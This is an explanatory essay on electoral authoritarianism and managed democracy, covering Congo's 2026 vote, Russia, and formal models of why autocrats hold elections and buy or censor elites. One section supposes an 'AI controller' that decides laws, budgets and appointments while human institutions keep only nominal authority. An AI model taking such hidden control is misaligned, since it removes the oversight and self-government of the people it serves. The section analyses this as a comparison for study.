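# Electoral authoritarianism and managed democracy as models of institutions kept as façades

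## What electoral authoritarianism and managed democracy are

Under electoral authoritarianism, an authoritarian government holds regular multiparty elections but manipulates them so heavily that they are not democratic. The Republic of Congo held such an election in March 2026. President Denis Sassou Nguesso faced six little-known challengers and took 94.82% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Congo Republic's Sassou wins re-election with nearly 95% in tightly controlled vote*. The runner-up, a retired customs inspector, got 1.48%, and two of the best-known opposition figures had been in jail for nearly a decade.

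A façade institution keeps its formal powers and procedures while people outside it decide its important outcomes. The Congolese election fits that description well. Congo had rival candidates, polling stations, and a Constitutional Court with 15 days to examine any challenge from the losers. But many authoritarian regimes hold elections that their rulers can lose, and sometimes do.

### Competition that is real but unfair

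In the 1990s most observers called such regimes flawed or unfinished democracies. They described Zambia as "stuck in transition" and Albania as in "permanent transition". Levitsky and Way (2002), in *Elections Without Democracy*, proposed a separate label, competitive authoritarianism. They define it as a regime in which people widely regard formal democratic institutions as the main way to gain political authority, but incumbents break the rules so often and so seriously that the regime falls below the minimum standard for democracy. The opposition can still challenge the government in elections, the legislature, the judiciary and the media.

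Levitsky and Way later filled in the detail in their 2010 book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*. Elections come first because they can remove the ruler outright. Opposition parties in a competitive regime run national campaigns, and cheating has limits. Levitsky and Way point out that fraud came to about 10% of the vote in Serbia in 2000 and in Ukraine in 2004, which was enough to change a result but too little to make voting pointless. Elections can also be unfair without fraud, as in Botswana, where votes were counted reasonably cleanly. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang owned a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1.

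A legislature is an arena when the opposition holds enough seats to block something, or can at least use the chamber as a platform. Russia's lower house, the State Duma, rejected President Boris Yeltsin's nominee for prime minister on 31 August 1998 and again on 7 September, so Yeltsin nominated someone else.

Governments in electoral authoritarian regimes use courts against critics and rivals. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997, and in Malaysia, Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad used corruption and sodomy charges to imprison his chief rival. But a court that the government does not fully control can rule against it, as Ukraine's Supreme Court did in December 2004 when it annulled the fraudulent presidential run-off.

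Electoral authoritarian regimes usually control the television stations that most people watch and tolerate independent newspapers that few people read. Ukraine's presidential administration sent the major channels written orders on how to cover events. In Alberto Fujimori's Peru, the intelligence service signed contracts with private stations and paid them up to $1.5 million a month to limit coverage of the opposition.

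The book also changed the definition of democracy it used to assess these regimes. It added a fifth requirement, a reasonably level playing field, to free elections, universal suffrage, civil liberties and the absence of unelected overseers. The field counts as uneven only if incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends and are systematically favoured, and the opposition's ability to organise and compete is seriously impaired. The addition matters because much of the skew arises between elections, when no observers are present, and may violate nobody's civil liberties, as when a businessman friendly to the government legally buys a television station. Daniel arap Moi, then president of Kenya, openly said that politics "is not like football, deserving a level playing field".

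Levitsky and Way counted 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, more than there were full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. Ghana, Mexico and Slovakia later democratised, Malaysia and Tanzania stayed as they were, and Belarus and Russia became more authoritarian, which is a good reason not to call the whole group transitional. In a 2020 update, listed in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, Levitsky and Way found competitive authoritarianism also emerging in some countries with relatively strong democratic traditions.

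### Telling a façade from an arena

Levitsky and Way give three signs that an election is noncompetitive, and therefore a façade. Any one of them is enough. First, the authorities regularly bar major candidates, or make running so dangerous or costly that most viable candidates stay out. Second, repression or legal controls stop opposition parties from campaigning in public. Third, fraud is so massive that the official result bears almost no relation to what voters wanted.

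Congo's 2026 election shows at least the first two signs. The main opposition parties declined to field candidates, citing a lack of transparency. A Congolese human rights activist told Reuters that the authorities had suspended several parties and arrested campaigners before the vote. Only the president campaigned around the country, as the Associated Press reported in *Republic of Congo's President Reelected to Fifth Term, Provisional Results Show* (2026). The third sign is harder to establish. State television announced a turnout of 84.65%, though many polling stations in the capital had short queues or none. This is suspicious, but queues in one city are not enough to measure fraud across the country.

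Sassou first took power in Congo in 1979, held the country's first multiparty elections in 1992, and lost. He returned to power by force in 1997, after a civil war. The 1992 and 2026 elections both had candidates, ballots and an official count, but only the 1992 election decided who would govern.

To judge whether an election is a façade, it is better to ask whether opponents treat it as a workable route to power than whether the ruling party always wins, although opponents can misjudge their chances in either direction. Scholars commonly call the Kuomintang in Taiwan and the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in Mexico hegemonic parties, meaning ruling parties that allow legal opposition parties but in practice do not lose national power to them. Judged in 1990 only by these parties' record of victories, both countries' elections would have looked like façades. Yet Levitsky and Way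 count both countries among the competitive regimes of the early 1990s, and both parties lost the presidency in 2000.

The distinction also applies to each institution separately. A regime may hold elections that its opponents cannot win and still tolerate a court that sometimes rules against a ministry. Its control of parliament therefore does not mean that it controls every judge and editor in the country.

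Rulers may hold façade elections for reasons unrelated to choosing a government. In Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War, elections helped rulers claim legitimacy, gather information and hand out patronage. Where elections are an arena for real competition, the ruler also has to worry about losing. Evidence about how elections affect rulers therefore means little until we know which kind of election it comes from.

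### The scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy

The most widely used scale has four steps and comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg, which builds its data from the judgements of country experts. In an electoral democracy, elections are free and fair and the winners actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has a strong rule of law and a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive. Electoral autocracies fall below the line between democracy and autocracy, and closed autocracies rank lowest. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 57 electoral autocracies at the end of 2025.

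Electoral autocracy is V-Dem's name for electoral authoritarianism, a very broad class. At the end of 2025 it included both Hungary, where opposition parties could compete for national office, and Russia. Levitsky and Way's categories divide it in two by whether elections are real contests. Combining the two schemes gives five steps.

| Regime | Can the opposition win national power at the polls? | Examples |
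|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Yes, and courts and legislature check whoever wins | Chile, Uruguay, Czechia (2025) |
| Electoral democracy | Yes, but the checks on the winner are weaker | Argentina, Ghana, Poland (2025) |
| Competitive authoritarianism | Sometimes, against heavy odds | Kenya, Malaysia, Ukraine (1990s) |
| Hegemonic regime | Not in practice; the election is a façade | Egypt, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan (after the Cold War) |
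| Closed autocracy | No; national democratic institutions do not exist | China, Cuba, Saudi Arabia |

Countries move along this scale, and the boundaries between its middle steps are unclear. A ruler can make a country much more authoritarian without abolishing any institutions, by using more of what the political scientist Andreas Schedler calls the "menu of manipulation", the range of ways to control an election.

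### From guided to managed democracy

Managed democracy is a way of ruling rather than a further step on the scale. Officials keep up democratic procedure but decide in advance who may compete and roughly what the result will be. Governments first used the phrases "guided democracy" and "managed democracy" about themselves, whereas scholars coined "competitive authoritarianism" to classify governments.

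Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, called his rule from 1959 to 1966 Guided Democracy. He held that majority voting divided the nation and that a strong leader should steer it towards consensus. In 1960 he dissolved the elected parliament and appointed another. Indonesia held no national election between 1955 and 1971, so the original guided democracy was not electoral authoritarianism. President Ayub Khan of Pakistan adopted the phrase in the 1960s, and historians have since applied it to Poland between 1926 and 1939. The Polish case is closer to the modern meaning, because Józef Piłsudski and his successors dominated the government while opposition parties remained legal and sat in parliament.

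In Russia the practice came before the name. The political scientist Ivan Krastev, in openDemocracy's *'Sovereign democracy', Russian-style*, traces it to the 1990s and calls the Yeltsin version "directed democracy". In his account, elites used parties, elections and a varied press to stay in office, and elections could legitimise power but not transfer it. There was no ruling party. Krastev says the aim was to "monopolise the competition" for power, which is more ambitious than winning it. He is harsher on the Yeltsin years than Levitsky and Way, who class the Russia of the early 1990s as a regime with real competition. The Duma's revolt of 1998 suggests that Levitsky and Way were right at least about the legislature.

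According to *Sovereign Democracy and Shrinking Political Space*, the phrase "managed democracy" came from the Kremlin's public relations specialists. One of its open defenders was Sergei Markov, a Moscow political analyst who wrote *The Future of Managed Democracy* for The Moscow Times shortly before the presidential election of March 2004. He said the Kremlin's liberal economists used the term to mean that wise rulers must sometimes correct the voters, because most voters misunderstand the reforms that are good for them. He thought this was a natural stage between Soviet dictatorship and normal democracy. But even as a supporter, he conceded that the stage did not end by itself, since officials were outdoing one another in displays of loyalty faster than anyone was building democratic institutions.

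Opponents described much the same system. The Jamestown Foundation's *Managed Democracy* includes a list of its features from Grigory Yavlinsky, the founder of the liberal party Yabloko: the government controlled the media, candidates dropped out of races without warning or lost their right to run, judges ruled as politicians wished, and the Kremlin took over powers that had belonged to the regions. The first three fall under three of Levitsky and Way's four arenas.

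Nikolay Petrov of the Carnegie Moscow Center discussed the legislature in a talk published as *The Essence of Putin's Managed Democracy* (2005). He argued that Vladimir Putin was replacing the bodies named in the constitution with substitutes of his own design. The State Council was taking over from the upper house of parliament, and a new Public Chamber from the Duma, though both houses continued to meet. Petrov's wider definition of managed democracy had four parts: a strong presidency with weak institutions, state control of the media, elections that let elites legitimise their decisions, and visible short-term effectiveness that leads to long-term inefficiency.

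The label "managed democracy" did not last. After the Orange Revolution in Ukraine, the mass protests of 2004–05 that overturned a rigged election, the Kremlin's ideologists began to speak of "sovereign democracy" instead. By December 2006 Petrov (2006) had himself concluded that "managed democracy" no longer made sense for a country that had become so centralised. A later Carnegie paper was titled *Overmanaged Democracy*. By the 2010s, as Gel’man observes in *The Rise and Decline of Electoral Authoritarianism in Russia*, almost nobody described Russia as any kind of democracy. Many scholars had settled on the term "electoral authoritarianism".

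In September 2026 the ruling party, United Russia, won 349 of the Duma's 450 seats, according to official figures in Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026). Five other parties and four independents shared the remaining 101. The authorities had kept the true opposition off the ballot, and The Moscow Times' *United Russia Wins Record State Duma Majority* (2026) called the outcome "all but predetermined". By Levitsky and Way's first test, this was a façade election, even though six parties won seats.

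### The people a ruler needs

A ruler who manages elections needs people to disqualify candidates, count votes, pay television stations and, if necessary, command the riot police. The ruling coalition consists of the people whose active support the ruler needs to stay in power, such as officers, governors, party bosses and business owners. It is much smaller than the electorate, and each member can do the ruler far more harm than a single voter can.

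Rulers keep such people on their side, and neutralise possible opponents, partly by co-optation, which means winning them over with seats, money, jobs or limited influence. The Unity party, which Putin created in 1999 as prime minister, had little ideology. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as exchanging Kremlin favours and access for political support. Rulers usually back co-optation with threats. Cambodia's government told business owners that financing the opposition Sam Rainsy Party would be economic suicide, and the party ran short of money without the government having to ban it.

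### The same arrangement with an AI in control

One can also imagine an AI system, instead of a person, holding power behind the façade. An AI controller is a hypothetical AI system that decides important political outcomes while human institutions keep nominal authority. Citizens would still elect a parliament, ministers would still sign decrees and judges would still hand down rulings, but the AI system would decide the laws, budgets and appointments. Which findings about electoral authoritarianism would carry over to such an arrangement?

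A cabinet that follows an AI system's advice nine times out of ten still governs if it can refuse the tenth time and make its refusal stick, so influence alone does not meet the definition. The definition is met when refusal changes nothing, or when nobody in office can still refuse. This is the same distinction between an arena and a façade, applied to a machine and a government instead of a ruler and an opposition.

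There is no known case of an AI controller, so conclusions about one have to come from comparison with human rulers. For each finding about human rulers, one has to ask what condition produced it and whether an AI controller would face the same condition. For example, rulers buy off governors because they need them to obey. An AI system that needed no governors would lack that motive, but one that depended on people to run its power stations and data centres might have a similar one. The evidence on human rulers comes from formal models, country histories, cross-country statistics, field experiments, fieldwork, surveys, and election forensics (statistical tests for traces of fraud in published results). Studies of AI systems provide evidence about the AI side.

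## Models of why rulers hold elections they do not expect to lose

Over 80% of authoritarian regimes hold legislative or executive elections, according to *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen, 2024). This seems odd, because an election gives a ruler's opponents a date to gather and something to be angry about, and a ruler who controls the police and the treasury could presumably do without one. According to Good Authority's *You’d think dictators would avoid elections. Here’s why they don’t*, autocrats accept a short-term danger of protests and coups in return for long-term benefits.

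Much of the work on how rulers benefit from these elections uses formal models. Researchers reduce a political situation to a few players, specify each player's choices, information and payoffs, and work out mathematically what the players would do. A model can show that an explanation is coherent and what assumptions it depends on, but it cannot show that any actual ruler held an election for that reason.

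### A margin large enough to discourage defection

Rulers have good reason to worry about their own allies. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik report in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (2016) that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. A governor who is thinking of breaking with the ruler wants to know whether voters and other officials would follow him. Beatriz Magaloni, writing in 2006 about Mexico's PRI, argued that a landslide is evidence that they would not. In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), Simpser extended the argument to fraud. Governments that cannot lose an election still cheat blatantly, he argued, because excessive manipulation makes them look strong to bureaucrats, parties, unions and business owners as well as to voters.

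A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A ruler depends on three governors. Each stays loyal only if he thinks the ruler's true support is above 50%, and the ruler can survive one defection but not two. The governors cannot observe true support, but they know each extra point of fraud takes more money and more willing officials than the last. They believe nobody in the country could organise more than 15 points.

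Suppose the governors think fraud can add at most 15 points to the ruler's vote share. If he announces 55%, they infer that his true support is between 40% and 55%. If they think every value in that range is equally likely, they put the chance of a true majority at one in three, and all of them defect. If he announces 75%, they infer that his true support is at least 60%, and all of them stay. A ruler with 45% support cannot announce 75%, because he would need 30 points of fraud.

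In this example a ruler has to announce more than 65% to prove that he has a majority. A ruler with 55% true support would win an honest count, but he still has a reason to add more than ten points. Once the governors expect this, they can infer that a ruler who announces 55% probably lacks a majority, because any ruler with one could have announced more than 65%.

Announcing the figure publicly also matters, because a governor who is thinking of defecting has to guess what the other two will do, and he knows they have seen the same figure. The ruler could not get this effect by showing each governor an opinion poll privately.

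The evidence for the theory is mixed. Ananyev and Poyker, in *Do dictators signal strength with electoral fraud?*, tested it on Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, using the results and a regionally representative opinion survey. They found more manipulation in places where the regime was more popular, which they take to be the opposite of what the theory implies. Larger margins for the pro-regime party also failed to have the expected deterrent effect. The first finding seems less damaging than the second, because if the ruler wants to impress a national elite, only the national total matters, and he can have the votes manufactured wherever officials are most willing. The lack of deterrence is harder to explain, though this is only one election.

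*Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud* (2016) explains excessive fraud without signaling, by modeling the local agents who do the cheating. These agents have their own interests and tend to move as a herd, so they usually supply either more fraud than the ruler wants or less. The model predicts that fraud will rise with the ruler's genuine popularity, and anomalies in precinct results from Russia's 2011 and 2012 elections provide preliminary evidence for this. On this view, a landslide is partly an unintended result of officials all expecting the ruler to win, and a governor who understood this would infer less from it.

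### What a result that everyone knows is false can still show

In the example, the governors did not know how much the ruler had cheated. Suppose instead that they have compared the real counts from their provinces and know that true support was 45%, and the ruler announces 75% anyway.

The governors learn nothing good about the ruler's popularity, but they do see evidence that he controls the state machinery. He could organise 30 points of fraud, twice what they had thought possible. Thousands of officials falsified the count, the courts let it stand, and nobody important refused. A governor who defected would have to face those same officials, so he stays loyal if he cares more about who will hold office next year than about who deserves to.

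Gehlbach and Simpser (2015), in *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control*, formalize the governor's reasoning. In their model, a bureaucrat works for the ruler only if he believes that the ruler's hold on power is secure. Electoral manipulation can strengthen that belief, so the bureaucrat does work he would otherwise have withheld. Manipulation is more likely when the bureaucrat's career depends on the ruler.

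Leventoğlu and colleagues ask what stops a weak ruler from declaring victory whatever the count, if doing so is enough to show strength. Some kinds of fraud must therefore be hard to carry out. A handful of people in the capital can invent a national total, but getting officials in thousands of polling stations to sign false returns takes an obedient organisation. The method of the fraud therefore matters more than the size of the announced margin, and outsiders often cannot see the method. If Congo's suspiciously high turnout in 2026 was false, for example, the figure alone cannot show whether officials across the country produced it or a few people made it up.

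Leventoğlu and colleagues base their own model on the difference between a ruler's strength and his popularity. Strength is his ability to coerce people, which he knows better than anyone else does. Popularity is how satisfied citizens are with him, which nobody, including the ruler, knows in advance. They point out that a ruler cannot use an election to signal popularity he does not know he has.

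In one model, the ruler decides whether to hold an election, whether to falsify it, and how much to share with elites and citizens. Elites may attempt a coup and citizens may revolt. Holding an election signals strength in only one situation, when people think the ruler is probably weak but popular. A strong ruler then holds an honest election and accepts some risk of unrest, which a weak ruler would not risk. A ruler whom everyone already thinks strong does not need to send this signal.

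This is a serious challenge to Magaloni and Simpser, in whose accounts secure rulers still signal their strength. One possible reply is that a reputation for strength fades, and the model leaves out later elections in which the ruler might need to renew it.

### The dictator's dilemma

In late 1989, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had assembled for him. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the episode to introduce the dictator's dilemma, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe named in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less truthfully they tell him what they think of him, so he may be in most danger when everyone around him is praising him.

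Elections can show a ruler which districts have turned against him, because a secret ballot lets people express discontent at little risk. He can then punish those districts, buy them back or intimidate them before the next vote. Leventoğlu and colleagues trace this account to several scholars, including Michael Miller (2015), and treat providing information as the most basic function of authoritarian elections. The ruler can also learn about his own subordinates. Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009), in *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, give the example of local elections in China, where a local official's poor result shows national leaders that he is incompetent or disliked.

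Elections can inform a ruler about both his governors and his voters, but these two uses can interfere with each other. If he promotes governors for high vote totals, he learns which of them can produce high totals, whether by governing well or by stuffing ballot boxes. The more they stuff, the less he learns about the voters. A bad result that shows the ruler where he is weak may also show his rivals.

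Gehlbach and colleagues turn the dilemma into a model with two players, a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public show of support but know that people in a repressive country may be faking it. The ruler can call out the security forces, which keeps him in power but is costly and may be unnecessary. If he does not, the opposition may challenge him, and he falls if he is unpopular. His decision therefore depends on what the opposition believes about his popularity as well as on what he believes himself.

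A partly honest election can help the ruler here. Let *b* be the shared belief that he is popular, and *k* the cost to the opposition of mounting a challenge, as a fraction of what power is worth. The opposition holds back only if it is at least 1 − *k* sure that he is popular. The ruler designs an election that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes wins if he is not. If *f* is the chance that an unpopular ruler wins, the highest value of *f* at which a victory still convinces the opposition is

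*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*k* / (1 − *k*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that both sides think the ruler is as likely to be popular as not, and that the opposition will challenge him unless it is at least 75% sure he is popular. The formula then gives *f* = 1/3. In twelve such countries, six rulers are popular and all six win. Of the six unpopular rulers, two win through fraud and four lose. Six of the eight winners are popular, so the opposition can be exactly 75% sure that any winner is popular, and it does not challenge him. Eight of the twelve rulers survive without calling out the security forces, compared with only six if there were no elections.

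More repression makes shows of support less believable, which lowers *b* and therefore *f*. A more repressive ruler has to hold a more honest election for anyone to believe his victory, and runs a greater risk of losing. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that this fits the apparent rarity of such elections in highly repressive autocracies.

The model depends on the demanding assumption that the ruler can commit in advance to a certain degree of honesty. He might do so by letting particular opponents run or by admitting observers to particular cities. But a ruler who sees a bad count coming in will be tempted to change it, and if the opposition expects him to, his victory convinces nobody. The ruler in the model also has to decide, before he sees the result, whether to call out the security forces. The election can therefore help him only by persuading the opposition, because he learns the result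 too late to save himself. This is a narrower benefit than the one Miller and others have in mind, where the ruler stays in office and acts on what he learns from the vote.

### Seats as prizes

A ruler has to reward many ambitious people and cannot reward them all at once. Ellen Lust-Okar, writing on Jordan, and Lisa Blaydes, writing on Egypt, describe parliamentary elections as a way of letting such people compete for the rewards. Members of parliament in these countries have little influence over policy, but they get access to ministries, permits, public contracts and often immunity from prosecution. Voters choose candidates who can bring jobs and services to their family, tribe or district. Lust-Okar calls this "competitive clientelism".

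The system costs the ruler little because candidates pay for much of it. Gandhi and Lust-Okar report that Egyptian candidates often spent millions of pounds, though the legal limit was 70,000 pounds (about $12,300) and national income per head was under 9,000 pounds. The ruler also avoids some blame, because a businessman who loses an election he thinks reasonably fair has less reason to resent the ruler than one whom the ruler has passed over for an appointment.

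Losers have to believe that they may win a later election, and in Egypt and Jordan they had reason to. In the six multiparty legislative elections that Egypt held from the mid-1980s, between 19% and 40% of members kept their seats. In Jordan in the 1990s, fewer than 20% of deputies returned to parliament. Turnover was high partly because these parliaments were weak. Since a deputy can do little about policy, voters take little notice of parties, and many candidates stand for each seat. The lowest-placed winner then finishes only slightly ahead of the highest-placed loser, who concludes that he nearly won and pays for another campaign.

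The spoils-sharing explanation is the best documented, because candidates' spending and turnover can be counted. It does not explain presidential elections, though, because the presidency is a single prize that the ruler means to keep. High turnover also does not prove that the ruler wanted it, since voters may simply have been disappointed in their deputies.

### Legal parties and banned ones

A ruler who decides which parties are legal can also set his opponents against one another. Lust-Okar calls the result a "divided structure of contestation". Legal parties have seats, salaries and a public platform to lose, so they hesitate to join banned parties in the streets. Banned parties, which have little to lose, come to see the legal ones as collaborators. The legal parties then quarrel among themselves over whether to boycott the election, whether to form a coalition and whether to accept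 the result. Russia's 2026 parliamentary election had a similar division between tolerated parties and an excluded opposition.

How divided a ruler wants voters to be seems to depend on how he justifies his rule. Gandhi and Lust-Okar argue that a king benefits when votes scatter across many parties, because he can present himself as the arbiter of a divided people. A president who leads a dominant party instead wants the votes for himself.

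A divided opposition does not show that the ruler divided it, because opposition parties also disagree about policy and the use of violence, and would do so under any electoral rules. Campaigning can also make a legal party stronger. Gandhi and Lust-Okar quote Schedler's observation that elections demoralise an opposition when they display the ruling party's power, but reinvigorate it when they reveal that this power rests on manipulation.

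### Winning as a claim to rule

The oldest explanation is that a ruler who wins an election can say the people chose him. Schedler, in *Elections Without Democracy* (an essay with the same title as Levitsky and Way's), writes that electoral authoritarian regimes seek "at least a semblance of democratic legitimacy" at home and abroad. Rulers hold elections partly because foreign governments demand them. At home, opponents who take part lend the result some of their own credibility.

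A fraudulent election can still help justify a ruler's power, partly because not everyone knows about the fraud. Szakonyi and Reuter (2021), in *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support*, ran a survey experiment after Russia's 2016 elections and found that voters withdrew support from ruling-party candidates who committed fraud. The effect was especially large among strong supporters of the regime, who were also more likely to have believed beforehand that elections were free and fair. In the full paper, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) conclude that the regime therefore has strong incentives to hide or limit its fraud.

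This fits poorly with the signalling theory, in which a ruler gains by letting people see what he can get away with. Both can be true if different audiences know different things. A governor knows the real count in his province, but a loyal voter who watches state television may never hear of it. The same fraud can then frighten the governor and reassure the voter, until somebody publishes the real count.

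Higashijima's *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* applies Wintrobe's phrase "the dictator's dilemma" to a related trade-off. Heavy manipulation destroys much of what a ruler could gain from an election, but a very transparent election is hard to win by a large margin. He argues that rulers who can mobilise support by distributing money and benefits rely less on blatant fraud.

### How to tell the explanations apart

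The survival of a regime that holds elections does not show that the ruler holds them because they help him last. A strong regime may last for other reasons and be secure enough to hold elections, so whether elections prolong a regime's life is a separate empirical question. Even if they do, that need not be why they exist. Gandhi and Lust-Okar point out that many authoritarian regimes inherited elections and parliaments from colonial powers, and that others introduced them after the Cold War to win international acceptance. They warn against inferring why elections exist from the roles that elections seem to play. They also criticise scholars for generalising from a few unusual countries, above all Mexico, China and Egypt.

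To separate the explanations one needs to observe what a ruler does when they call for different behaviour.

| Proposed reason | What a ruler with this reason would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To discourage defection | Pay for a wider margin than he needs and publicise it | Elites defect as often after landslides as after narrow wins |
| To gain information | Keep an accurate private count and act on it | Results never affect where he spends money or whom he dismisses |
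| To share out spoils | Let loyal candidates defeat one another | He protects sitting deputies from loyal challengers |
| To divide the opposition | Change who may compete when opponents begin to unite | Legal parties join banned ones in protests as readily as before |
| To claim a right to rule | Hide fraud from his supporters | Supporters learn of fraud and do not mind |

The clearest test of a ruler's motive is whether he would be content to keep the result secret. He would be if he wanted only information, but a ruler who wanted only to intimidate would have to publicize the result and would not need an honest count.

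Gandhi and Lust-Okar report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that rulers work harder to get out the vote when the head of state is on the ballot than in parliamentary elections. Presidents seem much less concerned about whether particular deputies return to parliament. This would make sense if presidential elections served mainly to discourage defection and parliamentary ones mainly to share out spoils.

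Leventoğlu and colleagues are unusual in also trying to explain why some rulers hold no elections. In their model, a ruler whom people believe to be weak and unpopular avoids elections because they would probably confirm his unpopularity. A ruler whom people believe to be strong but unpopular holds an election. If he loses and really is strong, he falsifies the result. If he loses and is weak, he makes concessions or hands over power, which at least lets him leave peacefully.

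A ruler whom people think both strong and popular may also do without elections, because uncertainty about his popularity makes a revolt riskier. The model's example is Brunei, where the sultan has ruled under a state of emergency since a failed revolt in 1962 and neither he nor the appointed legislature has faced an election. Brunei also fits a simpler explanation, that a ruler with oil money, contented subjects and no organised opposition has no need of elections. Deciding between the two would require measuring what people believed about a ruler's strength and popularity before he chose whether to hold an election.

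## Models of what control costs and how rulers keep it cheap

A ruler who holds elections still has to pay for friendly television, censors, police and the support of allies, which leaves less money for wages and hospitals. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models how he divides the money. The model describes what they call an informational autocrat, a ruler who stays in power mainly by convincing the public that he is competent, whether or not he is.

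### What the public can see

In the model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and good economic years are more likely under a competent one. A small elite, such as people with access to private media, knows which kind of ruler the country has. The public does not know, but only the public is numerous enough to overthrow him. It has to judge his competence from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite tells it.

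A competent ruler can show his competence without spending anything, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence. The elite can keep quiet about an incompetent ruler but cannot convincingly slander a competent one. So a single unconvincing broadcast, or one hostile message that gets past the censors, proves that the ruler is incompetent, and the public revolts.

All the money comes out of national output:

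output = living standards + propaganda + censorship + payments to the elite.

An incompetent ruler falls in a bad year because spending anything on persuasion would push living standards below what a competent ruler provides even in a bad year, and so reveal his incompetence. In a good year he has a surplus. He gives the public the living standards a competent ruler would provide in a bad year and spends the rest on hiding his incompetence. Citizens then cannot tell whether they have a competent ruler with bad luck or an incompetent one with good luck.

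### Why some methods replace each other and others do not

The chance that this lucky but incompetent ruler survives is

[1 − *s*(1 − *x*)] × *P*/*F*.

Here *s* is the share of elite groups that refuse the ruler's money and speak out, and *x* is the share of their messages that his censors block. *P* is his spending on propaganda, and *F* is what he would have to spend for it to be certain to convince. He needs the public to hear nothing damaging from the elite and also to believe the propaganda. The part in square brackets is the chance of the first, and *P*/*F* is the chance of the second.

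One more percentage point of censorship adds *s* × *P*/*F* points to his chance of survival. The gain is largest when the whole elite speaks out and zero when he has bought everyone, because the censors then have nothing to block. Censorship and co-optation are therefore substitutes. The gain also grows with *P*, because silencing critics does little for a ruler whose own broadcasts convince nobody. The same is true of buying critics, so propaganda complements both methods.

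These results assume that all members of the elite are alike. If some have scruples about taking money, the ruler may do best to bribe the others and censor those who refuse, in which case censorship and co-optation complement each other.

The price of the elite's silence depends on how much a hostile message would matter, because a group that takes the money gives up some chance of getting a better ruler. If the censors would probably have blocked its message anyway, the group gives up little and accepts less money. If the propaganda is convincing, a hostile message could decide whether the ruler survives, so silence costs more. The total price is *a*(1 − *x*)*P*, where the constant *a* is higher when the elite would gain more from a new ruler and lower when the elite consists of many small groups, because each then expects its own message to matter less.

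### A budget with two stable outcomes

The numbers in this example are invented. A good year brings in 8 units more than a bad one. Fully convincing propaganda would cost 10 units, as would blocking every message if the whole elite spoke out. The constant *a* is 3.

Suppose first that members of the elite expect one another to take the money. The ruler spends 2 units on propaganda and pays 3 × 2 = 6 for silence. No hostile message gets out, so he survives if the propaganda convinces the public, which has a 20% chance of happening. He keeps paying because his best option without paying, splitting the 8 units equally between censorship and propaganda, would give him only a 40% × 40% = 16% chance of survival.

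Now suppose they expect one another to speak out. The ruler splits the money equally, as before. Spending on propaganda is twice as high, which makes a hostile message more valuable, although only 60% of messages get through. Buying silence would now cost 3 × 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 units. That would leave 0.8 for propaganda and an 8% chance of survival, so he keeps censoring.

| | Buying the elite | Censoring the elite |
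|---|---|---|
| Payments to the elite | 6 | 0 |
| Censorship | 0 | 4 |
| Propaganda | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that no hostile message gets out | 100% | 40% |
| Chance that propaganda convinces | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of survival | 20% | 16% |

The same ruler with the same budget can end up either censoring or buying the elite's silence, depending on what members of the elite expect of one another. When both outcomes are possible, buying the elite gives him a better chance of staying in power. But a ruler who is censoring cannot switch to buying on his own, because the elite then asks for more than its silence is worth to him. Guriev and Treisman suggest this may help explain why otherwise similar dictatorships differ. In 2013 Iran had the world's strictest limits on internet content, while Morocco, where the monarchy relied on patronage, had some of the loosest.

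Citizens in the model judge their rulers rationally. Suppose that 100 countries have such rulers, half of them competent, and that a competent ruler has a good year 60% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. Then 20 competent rulers have a bad year and 20 incompetent rulers have a good one. If those incompetent rulers buy their elites, four of them survive. A citizen who sees poor living standards, convincing propaganda and no hostile messages therefore lives under a competent ruler in 20 cases out of 24. She is right to support him, and she thinks better of him than she did before the bad year. If good years brought in far more money, more incompetent rulers could afford to produce the same signs, and at some point citizens would stop believing any ruler who produced them.

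In the model, police make revolt less worthwhile for the public. The elite then has less to gain from speaking out, so the ruler can buy its silence for less money. Even so, he uses force against the public only when he could not otherwise survive, and then only as much as he needs to make the other methods work. This result assumes that force is expensive, because if he could use it to deter revolt cheaply, he would use no other method.

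The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a competent ruler has nothing to hide and so never pays for propaganda, censorship or silence. Guriev and Treisman give Singapore's rapid growth as an example of competent rule, but they also name Lee Kuan Yew, who controlled the country's press, as a pioneer of informational autocracy. A competent ruler may still want to silence people who object to something other than his economic record, and the model leaves such people out.

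### The record since 1946

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) examined whether rulers have become less violent. They collected data on every leader who first took power after 1945 and then ruled a nondemocracy for at least five consecutive years. They used more than 950 sources to estimate the political killings under each leader up to 2015. They counted executions, assassinations, deaths of political prisoners in custody and shootings of unarmed protesters, but not deaths in two-sided fighting. They then grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took office.

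| Share of leaders with | Earlier group | Leaders from the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
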